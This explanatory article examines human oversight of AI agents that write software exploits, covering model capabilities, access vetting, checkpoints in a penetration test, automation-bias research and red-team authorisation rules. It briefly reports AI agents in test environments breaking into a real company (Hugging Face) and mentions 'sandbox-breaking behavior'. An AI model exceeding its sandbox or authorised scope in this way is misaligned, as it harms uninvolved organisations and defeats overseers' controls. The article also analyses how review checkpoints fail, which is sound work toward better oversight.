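# Human oversight of AI-assisted exploit development

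## What is AI-assisted exploit development, and where can people check it?

AI-assisted exploit development is the use of AI models to turn flaws in software into working attacks. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes in a program or its configuration that let someone do things they should not be able to do, such as read a stranger's medical records or take over a server. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. The payload is the part of the attack that produces its effect on the target. Exploits for the same vulnerability can carry different payloads, such as one that leaves an empty file as proof of access or one that wipes the disk.

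Much of this work is legal and useful. In a penetration test, the owner of a system authorises people to attack it to find its weaknesses. A red team is authorised to imitate a real attacker against an organisation. Researchers also attack their own copies of widely used programs. They report what they find privately to the maintainers and publish the details later, which is called coordinated disclosure. All these people need exploits because an exploit can show whether a flaw is dangerous, which is often unclear from reading the code.

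Early AI systems for this work needed a person to run their commands. PentestGPT, a research system from 2024, could plan an attack and propose commands, but it produced only text, so a human operator ran each command and pasted back the result. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's move from such systems to agents through 81 papers, including two from 2023 and 37 from 2025. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools, such as a command line. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, sets the limits and keeps the records. An agent can go from request to result without anyone present, which removes the pause in which an operator could reconsider a command, though it is unclear whether that pause prevented much harm.

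### What the models can do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and limited access to a small group of companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to search overnight for vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and woke to a complete, working exploit.

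Beyond that anecdote, the same researchers counted how often two models could write working exploits. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the component that runs the code in web pages. Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 148. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 try to turn those vulnerabilities into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, and another 29 times it gained control of the processor's registers, a step toward a working exploit. The increase from two to 181 is very large, but these exploits worked in the JavaScript shell, a program that runs the engine by itself, so they are not 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer.

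Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers and other machines. It wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues call this "fully autonomous", meaning that no human helped find or exploit the flaw after the first request. Opus 4.6 had exploited the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. The team had asked Mythos Preview for exploits to help sort its findings by severity. From the source code alone, the team might have concluded that a standard defence made this flaw harmless, but the exploit showed that it did not.

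The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run. It picked out 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. Several thousand scans of the kernel also turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not exploit any of them. The model produced many of the results on its own, but for some of the browser exploits, people worked with it to make an initial result more severe.

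The April figures were small compared with those from later in the year. OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, and researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Each exploit could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. A comparable study in July, using an older OpenAI model, produced less than a fifth as many. A reviewer who spent an hour on each of the 948 exploits would need about 24 working weeks.

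As of December 2026, the makers of the strongest models decide who may use them for exploit development. Anthropic's current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone may use Fable, but automated checks called classifiers block requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a three-tier vetting scheme (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Enterprise customers outside the scheme can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities.

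OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for some approved customers in Daybreak Red, its access tier for penetration testing and red teaming, and promised it to the rest of the tier within weeks. By default, the model accepts requests from these customers' programs only when they come from approved networks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). Shao reports that Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

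A model that anyone can download has no such gate. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran one of these models, Kimi K2.5, on ordinary university hardware without any provider's safeguards. It still completed about half of the steps on the practice machines it never broke into.

### One job, from target to report

He et al. divide a penetration test into reconnaissance, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploitation, privilege escalation (turning a little access into a lot), lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next) and reporting. A hypothetical test shows where a person could step in. Each of these points is a checkpoint, where work should stop until someone or something has checked it.

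Suppose a chain of clinics hires a testing firm to attack its appointment website. The firm first needs a model that will do the work, so the model's provider has to vet the firm by deciding whether it is what it claims to be. The clinics and the firm then agree on the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the owner has authorised for testing. They write it into the rules of engagement, along with the timing, the forbidden actions, the people to call and the way to stop. At this stage, somebody also confirms the targets by checking that each address on the list is the intended system and that its owner has authorised the attack. If the website's payment page runs on another company's machines, the clinics cannot authorise an attack on those machines, even if the page carries the clinics' logo.

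The agent now explores the site and finds that the booking form lets one patient see another's records. It has been touching live systems throughout, and each new address it finds again raises the question of whether that address is a permitted target. Next, the agent writes an exploit. In a payload review, someone examines the code before anyone uses it, to check whether it fetches one dummy record as proof or copies the whole table.

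Execution approval is permission to run a particular exploit, given immediately before it runs. Even if the code is fine, the timing may be wrong, for example at nine on a Monday morning when the waiting rooms are full. Live supervision begins once the exploit is running. If the attack works, the agent may gain access to a server from which it can detect several others, and then begin privilege escalation and lateral movement. The process then repeats, because each further machine needs a new exploit and a new decision to run it.

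At the end, the agent drafts a report and a person tries to confirm its findings. The report goes to the clinics if the flaw is in their own code. If the flaw is in a booking package that hundreds of other businesses also use, the package's maker has to hear about it privately as well, and someone should first make sure the flaw is real.

| Stage | Checkpoint | What gets through if the check fails |
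|---|---|---|
| Before the job | Vetting of users | A criminal with a professional's tools |
| Choosing the target | Target confirmation | An attack on a bystander's system |
| Finding a flaw | Target confirmation, at each new system | A slow drift out of scope |
| Writing the exploit | Payload review | More damage, or more copied data, than the test needed |
| Running the exploit | Execution approval, just before | A harmful action, or a sound one at a bad moment |
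| Running the exploit | Live supervision, during | A run that carries on after it has gone wrong |
| Reporting | Validation before disclosure | False alarms for maintainers, or a real flaw misjudged |

Few jobs have all seven, and a job can be safe without all of them. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the agent worked on a copy of the software in a sandbox, a container cut off from the internet and from other systems. Carlini and colleagues describe no human check between the request and the finished exploit. Another Mythos Preview agent then filtered the bug reports, and professional human reviewers validated the most severe before the maintainers received them. Placing human review there makes sense for this setup, because an exploit run against an isolated copy hurts nobody, and the outgoing report is the first thing that can do harm.

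The reasoning depends on the test environment staying isolated, but Riley recounts that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while pursuing a task. The reasoning also doesn't apply to the clinics, where the exploit reaches real patients' records as soon as it runs, so even a careful review of the final report comes too late to prevent that.

### What the person is there to do

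People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements. XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting* usefully distinguishes them, though XBOW sells autonomous testing and favours one of the arrangements. In what XBOW calls human-in-the-loop testing, the AI stops at each stage for a human tester, who reviews its findings for scope, then reviews its exploits for validity and safety before letting it proceed, and finally revises its report. In what XBOW calls human oversight, agents work continuously while people help set the scope, review results and step in only if needed. In a hybrid form, the AI tests on its own and people review the results afterwards.

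In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If she approves each step, the work stops until she acts. If she supervises, it continues unless she notices a problem, understands it and intervenes in time to prevent at least some of the harm. If she sees only results, the AI has already acted on the target, and she can only stop a bad report or an unready exploit from going further. XBOW argues that approval at every step leaves little chance of the AI straying out of scope, but slows the work dramatically and may become a liability because AI-driven attackers don't pause for review. Both claims are plausible, but XBOW gives no figures for either.

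A person can also be in the loop without checking anything. Lovelace and colleagues tested an older version of PentestGPT in which a human operator ran every command the system proposed and returned the full output. The operator could not choose actions, correct the model or change the plan. The operator could stop a command after 30 minutes, or earlier if its output showed that it was getting nowhere, but not because the idea behind it seemed bad. The researchers chose these rules because they wanted to measure the model without human help and the targets were practice machines. An auditor who confirmed only that a human had executed every command would not have found out that nobody was checking them.

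Their newer system had no such operator, but it had far more checking built in than the older one. A controller made of ordinary code sits between two AI roles, one that plans and one that executes. It hands out one task at a time and enforces the scope. It also records an observation only if it matches part of a tool's real output word for word, so an agent gets no credit for just claiming to have broken in.

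### When a check counts

So the presence of a person is a poor test of oversight. A better test is whether the check covers the harmful action and can stop it, and whether the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the agent alone and enough time and skill to judge it.

In the clinics' job, a reviewer who approves every exploit but is never told about the agent's scans will not learn that it has been scanning the payment company. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own note, "harmless proof of access", is checking the agent's description of the exploit. She needs the code, a record of what the code did to a copy of the website, or a list of authorised addresses that the agent did not help write.

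Checking an exploit takes time and skill that reviewers may not have. Carlini and colleagues, who are security researchers, spent several days verifying and writing up two of the Linux exploits that Mythos Preview had produced, and warned that they would be surprised if they had got everything right. They were very confident that the exploits worked but less confident that they understood them. The engineers who woke to a finished exploit could presumably see that it worked, but judging what else it might do takes a different skill, which they don't gain by getting the exploit from a model. A reviewer also needs the power to stop the action, so someone who can see and understand everything but may only add a comment cannot act as a check.

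A checkpoint is a rubber stamp if its approver almost never changes a harmful outcome. Approval rates can be a badly misleading way to identify one. Suppose two of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses only those two stops all the harm with an approval rate of 99.8%, which is just 0.2 percentage points below that of a reviewer who approves everything and stops none of it.

Two other quantities are more telling. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a checkpoint at all. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions reaching the checkpoint that the reviewer refuses there. Together they give a simple measure:

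share of harmful actions remaining = 1 − (coverage × detection rate)

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer sees 80 of 100 harmful actions and refuses half of them. She stops 40, and the other 60 go ahead (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). If she would refuse every harmful action but is never asked, coverage is zero and all 100 go ahead (1 − 0 × 1 = 1). If she is asked about all 100 but refuses only one in fifty, 98 go ahead, and the firm has a record of human approval for each.

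Because coverage and detection multiply, adding a point to the smaller one helps more. Starting from 80% coverage and 50% detection, ten more points of coverage cut the remaining share from 60% to 55%, while ten more points of detection cut it to 52%. Raising coverage can also lower detection. It usually means asking the same person more often, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag, gives some reason to expect her attention to suffer. If she sees every action but her detection rate falls from 50% to 30%, the remaining share rises from 60% to 70%.

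If two checkpoints in a row would each miss 60% of problems, together they would miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), provided that their failures are independent. Two reviewers who both rely on the agent's summary will tend to miss the same problems, so the share they both miss will be closer to 60%.

Coverage is probably the harder of the two to measure. A log of approvals contains only the actions somebody submitted for approval. Harmful actions that nobody submitted appear later, in an incident investigation, or not at all. The problem is acute in user vetting, because a provider that counts the applicants it turned away still can't count the people who downloaded a model without applying.

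The formula also doesn't penalize refusing harmless work, so a reviewer who sees every action and rejects them all scores perfectly, even though the clinics get no test. And it treats all harmful actions as equally bad. Suppose that 95 of the 100 harmful actions are brief scans of a neighbouring company's server and the other five delete patients' records. A reviewer who stops every scan but misses every deletion leaves 5% of the harmful actions, while one who stops only the deletions leaves 95%. Any clinic would prefer the second reviewer, but the formula gives her the worse score.

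## Why do people approve what they should refuse?

Psychologists began to measure automation bias when computers took over much of the flying on airliners. They call acting on a machine's wrong suggestion an error of commission, and missing a problem the machine did not flag an error of omission. In the clinics' test, a reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves a destructive payload because the agent labeled it harmless. If no alert appears and she therefore fails to notice that the agent has strayed onto the payment company's server, she makes an error of omission.

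*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed the right response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

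Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and displayed a wrong instruction another six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it stayed silent, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid made even more errors when its instructions were wrong, following an average of 3.92 of the six although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

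Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid was right about 88 times in 100, so the students who used it were only about as reliable as the aid. That is fine for flying a simulated plane but not much use in a reviewer, whose job is to catch the roughly 12 cases in 100 that the machine gets wrong.

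The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain the result. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. That feeling correlated at 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.66 with errors of commission.

### Attention and skill

In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both errors largely to attention and connected them with complacency, in which people watching an automated system detect its malfunctions less often than people doing the same job by hand. Complacency appears mostly when the person also has other work to do. Someone watching three things will look least at the one that has never failed, which is a sensible way to divide attention as long as it keeps working. Experts do this as well as novices, and practice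 does not eliminate it. People catch more failures when a machine's reliability varies than when it stays constant.

A person may look at contrary evidence without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. Parasuraman and Manzey recount a simulator study in which every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down. The same pilots insisted in an interview that they would never do this on such an alert and would only reduce the engine's power to idle. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested airline pilots and found that they tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A firm should therefore probably not rely on its reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

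*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a gloomier argument, mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when necessary. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong. But skill fades with disuse, and an operator who only watches gets no practice. She also lacks a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so the plant depends on skills that their successors will never acquire.

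Monitoring is hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Having the operator keep a log is of limited help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has little basis for judging those decisions, and Bainbridge calls monitoring them "an impossible task".

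Much of this applies to exploit development. A tester who wrote exploits by hand for ten years can draw on that experience when she reads an agent's code, but one who started after her firm adopted agents may never gain it. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. A reviewer asked to approve an agent's fortieth step also has to reconstruct the previous thirty-nine, which she did not perform.

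Bainbridge's argument is weaker where the work can wait, so it applies more strongly to live supervision than to payload review. The operator of an overheating plant has minutes or seconds to act, but an exploit that nobody has run yet can sit for a day while someone reads it. Bainbridge also proposed that systems shut themselves down automatically where doing so is easy and cheap. Penetration tests can often be stopped that way, at least before the agent has changed anything on the target.

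### Rare harm and repeated prompts

People also miss things because those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of positive cases even lower, at well below 1%, in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

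Several explanations may each be partly right. Searchers who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner or lean toward answering "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from June 2026, attributes most of the misses to searchers whose thoughts have drifted off the task. In the earlier example, two harmful requests in 1,000 is a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the lowest that Wolfe's team tested. It is an open question whether rarity affects people reading code as much as people scanning X-ray images, but code readers' minds presumably wander too.

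Repetition also makes warnings less effective. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. It fell less when the warnings changed in appearance. However, brain scans cannot show whether anyone would have obeyed the warnings.

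A second experiment by Skitka looked more directly at behaviour. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the same flight task, all with the monitoring aid. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. That half followed as many wrong instructions as the students who never saw the word. The constant reminder did not make them check, perhaps because they stopped reading it or never took it in. A dialog box with the words "Are you sure?" before each of an agent's commands is much the same kind of reminder.

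### Checking a language model's work

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, is more relevant to chatbot advice than flight simulator studies are. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

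Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

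A much larger experiment helps to explain which errors get through. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. The workers caught 82% of the errors where a number was mangled and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong row or column, but 31% of those that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

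Ignorance of the instructions only partly explains the mistaken approvals, because the instructions were on every screen. Comparing two numbers is easy, but it is harder to work out whether a matching number means what it should. Similarly, a reviewer of exploit code could well notice an address that isn't on the authorised list but overlook a command whose effects she would have to think through.

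Half of the workers also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the others did. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning about mental shortcuts. The effect was small, and these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Still, many approval forms have the same imbalance, requiring one click to approve and a written explanation to refuse. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way would remove the difference with little extra work.

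### What the remedies achieve

Training can reduce commission errors, in which people follow wrong instructions. In her second experiment, Skitka gave some students the usual instructions, told others that they must verify everything, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for students with the usual instructions. Telling students to verify everything made no significant difference, and neither approach reduced omissions. Perhaps it is easier to doubt an instruction that has appeared than to remember to check when none has. The physicians in Pakistan still made many errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much the training helped.

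The evidence that accountability makes people more careful is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this did not significantly change it. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. In the emissions experiment, offering the best 10% of workers a bonus of 75 pence had no effect. Video recording did more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who knew they were being recorded found more targets overall, though they still missed rare ones disproportionately. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval record helps investigators afterwards, but there is little evidence that it makes her check more carefully.

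Reviewers can also make their own decision before seeing the machine's, which reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The paper reports mixed results for explanations. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

A study of pathologists gives some idea of what happens when people form their own judgement before seeing an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one 29 times. The 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the 7% does not measure how often experts followed bad advice. Time pressure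 did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, but it made their errors larger. The study did not compare them with experts who saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether judging first helped.

To decide first, an exploit reviewer would have to read the code and write down what it does before opening the agent's description, which takes longer. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because the operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer.

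Adding a second person has produced surprisingly poor results. Skitka's pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This may be because her co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, but a second approver in a busy firm has other work too. Wolfe's team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing searchers to slow down. Becker and colleagues note that another team did find a benefit from two searchers, so the question remains open. A second reviewer who works separately and records her answer before hearing the first reviewer's is probably more useful than one who shares a screen with the first.

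Airports test screeners with software that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. The screener learns that it was a test as soon as she spots it, and she has to take remedial training if her score for the month is too low. The laboratory evidence for the general idea of planting targets is fairly good. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them, with no significant increase in false alarms. In Wolfe's experiments, only a similar remedy worked. It gave participants short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

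The benefit seems limited to the kind of item planted. In another of Becker's experiments, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were the same, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted letters drew people's gaze toward similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. A firm that plants only file-deleting payloads in its approval queue should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing an unauthorised target.

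Becker's team also used a large number of planted targets. It added 50 displays with planted targets to 250 displays, 25 of which contained a real one, so a quarter of the displays the students saw contained a target. To reach that share in a queue of 1,000 requests with two harmful ones, a firm would have to plant about 330 more. Planting fewer might work, but these experiments did not test that. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep the operator awake, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers that some requests are tests, and revealing each test afterwards, may prevent this loss of trust.

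Independently of this, planted tests also let the firm estimate the reviewer's detection rate, because it knows which requests it planted and can count how many she refuses. Without the tests, the firm would have no indication of that rate until an accident. The estimate needs a fair number of tests. If she refuses 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

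*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases gave no better sensitivity than using a second reader. A firm that already has two independent reviewers might therefore gain little accuracy from planted tests, though the tests would still measure how well its reviewers perform.

### The opposite error

People also reject good advice because a machine produced it, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, even when people knew the algorithm was more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The aversion grows when people see a machine make a mistake, even if the machine outperforms people overall.

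In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for software vulnerabilities. When they learned that a language model had written the fix they had chosen, they tended to switch to one written by a human, regardless of technical merit. Rejecting work because a model wrote it is a poor basis for refusal, since it raises the number of refusals without separating the harmful from the harmless. In the clinics' case, it could mean rejecting a safe proof that patients' records are exposed.

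Aversion to AI-assisted code may be fading where AI tools are routine. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code labeled with the author's job level and whether the author had used AI. Only the job level biased their ratings. If that holds for exploits, the seniority of the colleague who forwards one may influence a reviewer more than whether a model wrote it.

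Some suspicion of AI seems to help. About half of the workers in the emissions experiment had answered a survey about AI, most of them a week earlier, and those with less favourable views were more accurate. They wrongly rejected more good figures but let through fewer bad ones. However, people who distrust machines in general can still defer to the one they are using. Skitka's students underrated their aid by 13 percentage points and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

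### From cockpits and clinics to security teams

None of these experiments had security professionals decide whether to run an agent's exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so the exact percentages should not be applied to that decision.

Many of the participants had little at stake, which is one reason for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted experiments by who took part and what they did. Several of the studies that found clear automation bias had used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their real work. Experiments on students who use a joystick for course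 credit are probably a poor guide to how a tester who could lose a client would behave.

Radiologists are a troubling counterexample. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers misrated most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. However, a 30% error rate straight after a perfect run is an unusually harsh test, and nobody's health depended on the answers.

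Security experts have an advantage over radiologists because they can often test the AI's output by running it. If an exploit works against a copy of the clinics' website, they know it works there, whatever the agent wrote about it. They are also suspicious by profession, although no experiment here measured whether that suspicion extends to their own tools.

Skitka's students also had an easier task than a security reviewer is likely to have. They could check the aid at a glance against gauges on the same screen, which they knew to be accurate. A reviewer with 300 lines of exploit code and an agent's summary has nothing comparable unless someone has given her a record of a trial run. Without that record, she has to redo much of the agent's work to check it, so she is more tempted to accept the summary.

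## How do professional red teams authorise an attack?

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, whatever the intruder's motives, so professional testers worked out long ago how to get permission and whom to call when something goes wrong. Two documents describe the procedure well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-115, a general guide to security testing, in 2008. TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank (ECB) framework for red team attacks on banks and other financial firms. The ECB revised it in 2025 to fit new EU rules that require some firms to run such tests.

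### Permission and its limits

The procedure starts with written authorisation from the target's owner, which is meant to prevent an attack on someone who never agreed to one. The owner can refuse for any reason, and so can anyone else who owns part of the target, such as the payment company in the clinics' test. NIST advises consulting lawyers before any intrusive test, partly to establish who has to agree.

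The rules of engagement come next and are meant to stop testers who have permission from doing something the owner never had in mind, such as taking down the booking system on a Monday morning. Under NIST's definition, they also authorise testers to carry out the agreed activities without asking again, so human testers do not normally seek approval for each exploit. The owner rules out whole categories of action in advance and relies on the testers' judgement for the rest. Execution approval, which sellers of AI testing tools often present as the cautious option, is stricter on paper than the usual arrangement between owners and human testers.

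PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a widely used guide written by practitioners, warns that testers who neglect this stage risk scope creep, unhappy customers and legal trouble. These risks fall mainly on the testing firm, so it has a selfish reason to get the paperwork right.

EU law also requires some financial firms to get a public authority's approval. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), firms that the authorities select must undergo a realistic attack on their live systems, normally every three years. The firm proposes which of its critical functions to include, and the authority must validate that choice. The testers then write an attack plan, which both the firm and the authority must approve.

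The same rules limit who may attack. Outside testers must be insured and supply at least five references. Their team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. These conditions are meant to keep clumsy or dishonest people away from a bank's live systems. In exceptional cases, a firm may hire testers who don't meet some of these conditions if it takes and records steps to reduce the risk.

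### The few who know

A red team test is meant to show whether the defenders notice an attack, so it is much less useful if they know the date. TIBER-EU and the EU rules restrict that knowledge to a small control team inside the firm and to test managers at the authority, and nobody tells the defenders until the attack is over.

Because the test is secret, defenders who discover the intrusion will take it for a real one and may disconnect systems that customers depend on, or call the police. If they have heard rumours of a test, they may instead dismiss a real attack as part of it. The control team is there to prevent both mistakes. It should include people senior enough to receive reports of serious incidents, so that they can compare what the defenders have found with what the testers have been doing. NIST describes a similar role for a trusted third party, who checks whether an attack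 is real before the organisation responds to it. Both arrangements depend on the testers recording which servers they touched and when, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an attack was theirs.

The control team's leader can also suspend a test that threatens the firm's data or critical functions. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and the testers report their progress at least once a week. But the testers are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong, so the procedure also relies on them to stop. NIST recommends that testers who cause an incident, or come across a real intruder, tell the agreed contact and leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds.

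After the attack, the testers clean up so that leftover accounts, tools and passwords do not help the next intruder. The EU rules require them to restore what they changed, delete the credentials they collected and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. At this stage, the owner can refuse to accept the job as finished.

### A courthouse in Iowa

In September 2019, shortly after midnight, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, including the security of some of its buildings. An alarm went off, and the two men waited for the police. They showed the sheriff's deputies a letter of authorisation that listed state officials to call. The deputies called and seemed satisfied.

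The sheriff then arrived and arrested both men because, in his view, the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorise anyone to break into it. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. Six years later, the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

The dispute was mainly about who could give permission. The state ran the courts that sat in the building, but the county owned the building, and nobody had asked the county. The state and Coalfire also disagreed about what the state had permitted. The state's court administration said it had not intended or expected anyone to force their way into a building, while Coalfire believed the contract covered what its testers did. The dropped charges and the settlement suggest that the arrest was a mistake, but neither established who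 should have signed the letter.

The deputies called the telephone numbers in the letter and, in the middle of the night, reached someone who could tell them that this was a test. The call could confirm that the men were telling the truth about their employer, but not that their employer's client had the right to hire them for the test. Ownership of computer systems can be divided in the same way, often less visibly. A company may own the data on a server, rent the server from a hosting firm and run another company's software on it.

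### Standards for automated testers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. In April 2026 it released the Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard, for platforms that choose and carry out attacks themselves. The standard has 173 requirements in eight domains, including 26 requirements on scope, 20 on safety controls and 19 on human oversight. A platform can claim one of three tiers. The lowest has 72 requirements and is supposed to ensure that the platform stays in scope, stops immediately when told to and leaves a record. The highest has all 173 and is meant for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous testing.

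The standard also defines four levels of autonomy. Its requirement titles, listed in OWASP (2026), show that the human role shrinks from one level to the next.

| Level | What the platform may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L1, assisted | Run one technique, with no chaining | Choose the target, the technique and the settings |
| L2, supervised | Chain techniques within one phase of the test | Watch in real time and approve at set gates |
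| L3, semi-autonomous | Carry out a complete attack within fixed boundaries | Approve categories of action in advance |
| L4, autonomous | Run campaigns against many targets, discover new ones and adjust the scope | Review the work periodically |

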